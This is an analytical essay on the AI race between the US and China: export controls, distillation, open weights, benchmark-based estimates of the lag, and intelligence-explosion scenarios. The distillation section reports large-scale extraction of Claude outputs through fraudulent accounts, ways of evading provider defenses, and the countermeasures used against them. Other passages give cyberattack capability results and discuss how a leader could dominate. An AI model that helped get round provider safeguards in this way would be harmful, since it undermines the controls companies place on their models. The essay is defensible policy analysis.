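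Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said the company's market share in China had dropped to zero. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that controls on chipmaking equipment stop Huawei from meeting demand, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever exports Washington allowed. Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips it could have had, which supports the second point. But it did so after more than three years of American restrictions, which had given it good reason not to depend on Nvidia. The controls have probably strengthened China's determination to build its own chip industry, but the equipment restrictions have so far kept that industry small.

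## How followers catch up through open weights, papers and distillation

Besides improving their own methods, followers can learn from the leader in five main ways. The delays in this table are rough judgments, based mostly on the cases described below.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still needs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that something can be done | A goal worth spending on | The method and the means to carry it out | Several months |
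| Published methods | The recipe, sometimes with the dead ends | Data, chips and practical skill | Weeks to months |
| Staff who change employers | Unpublished know-how | The weights, the data and the rest of the team | Weeks to months |
| Distillation | Examples of what the leader's model does well | A capable model to train on them | Weeks from when the leader starts selling access |
| Open weights | The complete model | Chips to run it and, usually, the training data | Days |

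### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it published charts in which results kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning. OpenAI kept the algorithm and training data secret, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1's debut, DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model.

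OpenAI helped its competitors most by showing, with o1, that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked. Until then, a laboratory that put much of its compute into this kind of training risked wasting it. DeepSeek already had a suitable method, group relative policy optimization, which it had published in February 2024, but o1 showed how far such training could go. Three other Chinese laboratories announced rivals to o1 around the time of R1, which suggests that DeepSeek's speed was not due only to one team's talent and luck.

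DeepSeek had probably been more than four months behind OpenAI. Press reports of a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning at OpenAI appeared in November 2023, so the company may have had the basic idea for ten months or more before it showed o1 to anyone. If OpenAI had kept the model to itself, its competitors might have taken much longer to catch up.

DeepSeek disclosed far more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1. Its paper described the rewards and the stages of training, as well as two approaches that had failed: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through a tree of possible solutions. Many outsiders had suspected that o1 worked in one of these ways, so the paper saved them some expensive experiments. But DeepSeek didn't release its training data or code, and about a week after the paper came out, Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

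### R1's smaller copies

R1 also shows how easily a skill can pass from one model to another. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions generated during R1's development, and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on them. Those models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion. The table gives the scores DeepSeek reported on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math contest for American high school students.

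| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 79.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, trained on R1's examples | 72.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights, trained on R1's examples | 70.0% |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 63.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, trained on R1's examples | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, trained on R1's examples | 28.9% |
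| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 9.3% |

DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47 percent of the test problems after a long course of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after training on examples generated by R1. A developer with little compute therefore does better to train on a strong model's solutions than to repeat the research that produced them.

Contest math is especially well suited to distillation, because a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones before training. Examples of legal advice or of managing a long project are much harder to filter.

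### Know-how and theft

Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) explains that an algorithmic secret is often just a few sentences long, and that researchers frequently take such secrets with them when they change employers or countries. Toner leads Georgetown's CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Even a researcher who reveals no secrets has a sense of which ideas are worth trying, as Yao Shunyu presumably did when he moved from OpenAI to Tencent. But one person can't bring a whole team's skill, and what they know soon goes out of date.

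Some secrets are stolen. Toner cites an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and Linwei Ding, a former Google employee convicted in an American court in January 2026 of stealing files, many of them about AI chips. In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. Toner doesn't connect any of these cases to a particular Chinese model. The most damaging theft would be of a frontier model's weights, probably a file of several terabytes, because the thief would have the leader's current model without training anything.

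### The dispute over distillation

Distillation can't transfer a whole model, because the follower sees only the output of the leader's model. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics often use other companies' models for research. The dispute is about Chinese companies that use American models to build competing products. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms of use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

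In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When R1 came out, David Sacks of the White House said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to a House committee and added that DeepSeek had found new ways to get around its defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

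Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese laboratories and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Euronext.

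Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from account and network data, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. Outsiders can't check its counts, and conversation records don't show how anyone later used the answers. But Chinese researchers openly describe the practice. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. In November 2024, two months after o1's debut, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 of its answers to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. There is little doubt that Chinese developers distill American models, but it is unclear how much of their progress this explains.

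The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train R1's small copies, so they can't account for most of what its models can do. But the Shanghai researchers thought that about 10,000 good examples were enough to be useful. Anthropic says the laboratories concentrated on coding, reasoning and using software tools, where a modest number of examples might help a lot.

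American officials make the strongest claims about distillation. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused six companies of the practice and called it the "core" of their strategy rather than a supplement. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the period they give is wrong.

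Toner thinks distillation has probably helped Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely, and says public information doesn't show how important it is. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, also warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that converging test scores don't show why they are converging. Toner's judgment fits the evidence better than the agencies' does, because DeepSeek's published savings in training and memory came from its models' design, which nobody can copy from a chatbot's answers.

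### Denials and countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). American companies may well distill Chinese models, but R1's license expressly allows it.

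In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs to V3's basic training data. But it acknowledged that many of the web pages it had collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. If so, some distillation is unintentional, and a leader can't prevent it once customers post its model's answers online.

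In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that a Moonshot employee mocked the charge, replying that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in about two weeks. But Fable 5 had been available earlier, since access to it was restricted on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Even five weeks would be too short to build K3 from nothing but long enough to use Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, so the dates refute only the most extreme version of the charge.

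American companies try to prevent distillation by hiding their models' detailed reasoning, which is the most valuable material for training. Anthropic has also built tools to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on the types of account that distillers exploit most, and begun sharing what it finds with other laboratories and cloud companies. The September advisory also recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful. Detection tools make mistakes, however, and Toner warns that they would also flag legitimate customers.

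Washington has relied mainly on pressure to curb unauthorized distillation. TechRadar reported in the spring that the State Department had asked its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. American law was of limited help because export controls did not cover the practice as of June, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

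So far, Anthropic's countermeasures evidently haven't deterred distillers. The campaign it attributed to Alibaba began two months after Anthropic announced the measures and was larger than the three earlier campaigns combined, though Anthropic may simply have become better at detecting distillation. Anthropic also found that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

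The American accusation of distillation supports one part of the Chinese argument and undermines another. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close to the leader's, a leader that sells access to its models will find it very hard to keep their abilities to itself. But the Chinese companies would then depend on the leader much more than talk of blockade and breakthrough suggests, whereas they are more independent if distillation matters little.

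### Whether a copier can overtake

A follower that only imitates the leader's answers will normally stay behind. None of the small models trained on R1's examples did as well on the AIME as R1. Imitation also involves an unavoidable delay. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and the follower then needs two months to collect answers, train its own model and release it. The follower will be at least five months behind in whatever it learns this way. The leader can lengthen the delay by holding back its best models, but it then gives up the revenue from selling them.

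Developers often do more than imitate another model. They can collect answers from several American models and keep the best, so their own model may end up better rounded than any one of them. They can also continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solutions that work rather than for resembling the answers it learned from. In math and programming, where tests can settle what is correct, this means a model can surpass the one it was distilled from. DeepSeek found that its distilled models improved considerably with further reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers.

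Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader but is a poor way to overtake it. To pass the leader across the board, a follower would have to find new methods and test them at scale, which takes compute that Chinese companies lack. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion from its own experiments, writing that distillation is economical but further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, according to AsiaOne. Their warning is close to Liang's fear that China would always be a follower.

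### What open weights do to a monopoly

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives up exclusive control of that model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using and changing them, whatever the company or its government later decides. Chinese open weights shorten an American monopoly even if the American models stay closed, because once a Chinese company matches one of those models and publishes the result, the whole world has that capability, not just one more competitor.

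Open weights spread small models to almost everyone, but large ones mainly to companies and governments with data centers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take up about 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of ten H100s before the model had processed any text, and serving millions of people would take thousands of chips. A 7-billion-weight model stored the same way needs only 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

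Developers have taken up Chinese models quickly. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63 percent of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones.

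Quality and price both help explain this. In December 2025, 22 Chinese open models ranked above the best American one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, though Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings. Luong reports in the congressional commission's staff paper that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on an index of standard tests, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2.

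These figures measure interest among developers better than they measure use. Someone may download a model many times and never run it, and a company may serve millions of customers from a single download. Chen and Li cite a more direct measure, which is that in the first week of September 2026, Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the nineteenth week in a row on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. But OpenRouter probably exaggerates the Chinese share, because it attracts developers who compare models, and most users of ChatGPT or Claude don't go through it. The evidence does show that many developers outside China, including American ones, now have a real alternative. *Global Times* reports that nearly 200 American startups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

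### Whether Chinese companies will keep publishing

So far, competition has pushed Chinese companies toward openness. A company that closes its models while its competitors give theirs away risks losing developers. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Licenses have also become more permissive. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under a license that allowed almost any use.

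The 2026 releases fit this pattern. In July, Moonshot published Kimi K3, its best model at the time, while Washington was accusing the company of theft. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash in September, in keeping with Liang's assurances to investors.

Not all Chinese models are open, however. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, as a paid service. It could do this because its smaller models were already bringing developers into its cloud business. Other companies may do the same, particularly those with shareholders to satisfy. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that every way of making money from open models will last, and they see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting such models. Beijing might also decide that a model good at hacking is too useful to release openly.

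If Chinese companies stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had, but those would fall further behind the frontier every month. The countries that rely on Chinese models would lose the most, since they would again have to buy access from one of the two leading powers. China would lose less, because its laboratories could still distill American models, hire experienced researchers and learn from whatever others published, and Beijing could arrange for them to share methods with each other. Chinese companies will probably keep publishing openly while they are behind and need users abroad, but withhold more of their largest models.

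## How many months Chinese models trail

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, observers disagreed about whether it was weeks or months behind the best American models. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six.

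Testers' results differ almost as much, partly because "lag" can mean two things. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Nearly all published measurements are of the backward-looking lag, because estimating the forward-looking lag requires a forecast. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one if the leader is improving faster than the follower.

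### Combining many tests into one score

The research group Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both use a method that psychologists developed for exams. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. Estimating difficulty allows comparisons between models that attempted different tasks, because solving half of a hard set implies more ability than solving half of an easy one. Epoch AI's version estimates a difficulty for each whole test instead of each task.

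Using this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, a rough guide to China's position because most of the best open models are Chinese. Open models trailed by an average of three months in its earlier count and four months in its count for the first part of 2026.

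The later count also shows how unreliable it is to convert points into months. According to Epoch AI, the open models were behind by an average of 8 points, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, not four. Both figures can be right because scores rise in jumps. Just after a jump, the trailing model is many points behind the new leader, but the last American model with a similar score may be only a few months old.

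CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results on 1 May. It found V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance.

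Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI examined it in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which means it trailed by six months. In hacking, it was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and trailed by four months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking and got similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for the open models released between January and September 2025.

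Using Epoch AI's method, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3 and estimated that the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same reasoning applied to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and it has been under political pressure. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced out two CAISI leaders and that the agency had been blocked from publishing assessments. There is little sign that CAISI exaggerates the lag, since its hacking results are close to AISI's and it reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro. But if CAISI can't publish all its results, the ones it does publish may not be typical.

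### What a 3 percent gap is worth in time

Bloomberg Intelligence has reported one of the smallest gaps between American and Chinese models, using LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. According to 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, about 3 percent below the best model, one of Anthropic's, which scored 83.4. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year, 9 percent in May and, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), 6 percent in June.

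Working out how many months China is behind requires dividing the gap between the two percentages by the speed at which the leader's score was rising, which can't be calculated from these two scores alone.

| Leader's gain per month | Time that 2.3 points represent |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 weeks |
| 1 point | 10 weeks |
| 0.5 points | nearly 5 months |
| 0.2 points | nearly a year |

The gap in points could have shrunk this much even if Chinese models were still as many months behind. Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader. It trails by 12 points while the leader gains 2 points a month, but by only 2.4 points once the leader has solved most of the test and gains 0.4 points a month.

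Near the top of a test, a small difference in score can also mean a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were 14 times V4 Pro's. At that ratio, if the weaker model solves 97 percent of tasks, the stronger one solves 99.8 percent. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on each of CAISI's three math contests and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so the contests were of little use for comparing the two.

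A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. On Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, and Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model, in 22nd place with 1,488, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The difference is 2.6 percent, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.5 percent without changing any votes. Voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's about 56 percent of the time, which is a more useful measure of the gap.

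Arena is even worse than LiveBench for measuring a lag in months. Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 entered the ranking that week with 1,503, the same rating as its Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. By that measure, Anthropic had made no progress in nine months. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent in March and described it as "effectively closed", Caixin Global (2026) reported. That may be a fair description of what most users notice, but it is little help in estimating how many months Chinese models trail.

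### Why one model gets such different results

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index. Tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60 percent of the new version, and long tasks for AI agents count for more. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader immediately grew from 3 points to 12, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 46, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights.

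V4.1 Flash, which had come close to the top of LiveBench, did much worse here. An October update scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5's 36, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. One explanation is that developers had trained their models for the old public tests, and another is that Chinese models are weaker at long tasks. Artificial Analysis changed both at once, so we can't tell from its results which matters more.

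CAISI's results suggest that both do. CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the scores. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. But Chinese models don't trail on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7.

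Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on this index, so the American lead belongs mainly to them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, closer to Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, than to Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65, 19 points above K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max had appeared by then and may have narrowed the gap. The leader's score had risen by 7 points in about a month, so a 19-point gap may not represent a long time. Converting that gap to months requires knowing when an American model first reached 46 on the new tests.

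Developers also choose which results to advertise. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tests were about images or agents, hardly any covered serious mathematics, and none covered hacking. When Epoch AI tried K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

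The wording of a prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap on LiveBench. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for math problems and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

The gap between K3's general scores and its performance on long tasks is widest in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. On another test, with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

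The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this pattern. If Moonshot trained K3 on an American model's answers, K3 would improve most at the things those answers covered. They would include little help with hacking, because American companies try to block such requests. The two institutes switched off the outer layer of these safeguards when they tested the American models, so they measured more ability than ordinary customers can use.

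K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would give it a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by either American model. A patient attacker might therefore find K3 nearly as useful as those models, at least against a network where nobody notices the failures, but a company that wants an agent to do its accounts correctly the first time would not.

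A low price can make repeated attempts practical. AISI calculated that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved. V4 Pro's price advantage is much smaller against a cheap American model. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar ability, depending on the test.

### Models that outsiders can't test

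All of these measurements date an ability from the day a company released the model. If companies keep models to themselves first, the real lag is

lag between releases + time the American company waited − time the Chinese company waited.

Anthropic's staff, for instance, could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, until 9 June, three and a half months later. If a Chinese company released an equally good model five months after Fable 5, and had finished it two weeks before that, its true lag would be eight months. Unreleased models matter even more for the forward-looking lag. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag.

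Recent mathematical results show some of what Anthropic's unreleased models can do. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Anthropic model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers of an internal model's results on lattice cryptography, which The Record covered in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

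Rankings of public models exclude this work, so they probably understate Anthropic's lead, at least in mathematics. But the proofs don't show by how many months. Anthropic hasn't released the model, so there is no release date to count from, and Fable 5.2 might have found some of the same results with enough computing power. The lead will be easier to measure when a Chinese company's own model solves an open problem of similar difficulty.

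Chinese companies may hold models back too. According to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng wanted DeepSeek's next model to help its own staff first. But a model with private weights can still be ranked if outsiders can use it. Alibaba sells access to its closed Qwen models, and Artificial Analysis could test Kimi K3.1 Pro before Moonshot published its weights, so both count in the rankings.

Chinese companies also have reasons to release quickly. They need customers and attention, and scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety tests, which could add a month to the American delay. In a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant guessed that Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The participant put the true gap at about six months, when public scores suggested less than two. Outsiders can't check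 these guesses, but the American delay is probably longer.

### The lag since January 2025

The table pairs leading Chinese models with the American models closest to them in overall ability. The first three lags are based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Chinese model | American model of similar ability | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
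| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 5 months | scaling01 |

The lag grew in the second half of 2025 because Chinese scores stopped rising. Qwen3 scored 145.3 points in July, Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek V3.2 144.6 in December. Over roughly the same period, the best American score rose from 150 to 154. DeepSeek itself said that December that the gap was widening. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and was worse than Opus 4, an older American model, at agentic hacking and software tasks. However, the same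 model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in a math contest.

In the first half of 2026, Chinese companies recovered much of the ground they had lost. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, judged that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is typically about 3 points either way, or two and a half months of progress at the usual rate, and the table mixes three sets of tests. The growth in the lag in late 2025 is fairly certain because several Chinese models stalled at the same level. The difference between R1's four-month lag and K3's five-month lag could easily be noise. R1 was also an unusually good starting point for China, since DeepSeek copied a new method very quickly.

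The evidence from autumn 2026 is mostly in benchmark points rather than months, and it conflicts. American companies' lead narrowed on LiveBench but grew on the new version of Artificial Analysis' index. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and the crackdown on distillation. That figure is the upper end of a forecast, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, put the gap at only two to three months, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), but gave no measurement to support his estimate.

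The most likely lag for released models is therefore four to eight months, with no clear trend since January 2025. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months for V4 is a little low by this standard, and most of Liang's range of six to 18 months is too high unless he was counting unreleased models. Including those probably adds two or three months to the lag.

A lag matters more when AI is improving faster. Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". By scaling01's figures, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model with a five-month lead can complete tasks 2.4 times as long as the follower can, and one with an eight-month lead can complete tasks four times as long.

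## Whether a lead of months could be decisive

Released American models have been four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, so Chinese officials and scholars are about right that leads in AI are short. But whether the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others also depends on how much AI improves in those months and how quickly a government can turn a better model into power over its rivals.

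### How far ahead a few months puts the leader

If capability doubles every d months, a lag of L months leaves the leader ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

The table shows this factor for lags in the measured range.

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4 | 6.3 |
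| 1 month | 16 | 64 | 256 |

The second and third rows use real estimates from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The British institute estimates how long human experts would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. If progress sped up that much, a follower that stayed six months behind went from trailing by a factor of 1.7 in task length to trailing by a factor of 2.4. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't say by how much because the models solve nearly all of its longest tasks.

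These factors describe task length, and a model that handles tasks twice as long doesn't give its owner twice the power. The difference may not matter for translating documents. It matters most when a job has a minimum length, as when only the leader's model can get all the way through a network without help.

### How recursive self-improvement would widen the gap

Recursive self-improvement would increase the leader's advantage in two ways. It would shorten the doubling time, so the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability, which is why Liang Wenfeng's remark that progress is "non-linear" matters. It could also lengthen the lag, because the leader would have better AI researchers and more chips to run them on.

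Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to do all the work of AI researchers could set off runaway progress without any additional chips. Each improvement would provide more or better AI researchers, but the next improvement would also be harder to find. A simple version of their argument shows which effect wins. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and suppose that the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

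2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and a doubling time of 12 months falls to three months after four doublings. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last and progress slows to a crawl. The dividing line is 1, and Eth and Davidson think that the record of past research suggests r could be above it.

Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a chance of about 60 percent that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that they would compress more than ten. The paper equates a year of recent progress with a tenfold increase in effective compute. We can use that to see what would happen to a six-month lead:

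| Pace of progress | What a six-month lead equals at the recent pace | Advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 6 months | about 3-fold |
| Three years' progress in one | 18 months | about 30-fold |
| Ten years' progress in one | 5 years | 100,000-fold |

This assumes steady progress during the year and a follower that goes through the same acceleration six months later. The gap would then close again about six months after the leader's acceleration ended. The leader would be far superior for perhaps a year, but would dominate permanently only if it did something during that time that the follower couldn't undo.

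Davidson calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in its specific numbers. The results depend heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The paper assumes between 6 and 16 further tenfold gains, but nobody has measured this. The estimates also apply only after AI has fully automated AI research, which hasn't happened yet.

### What could stop the acceleration

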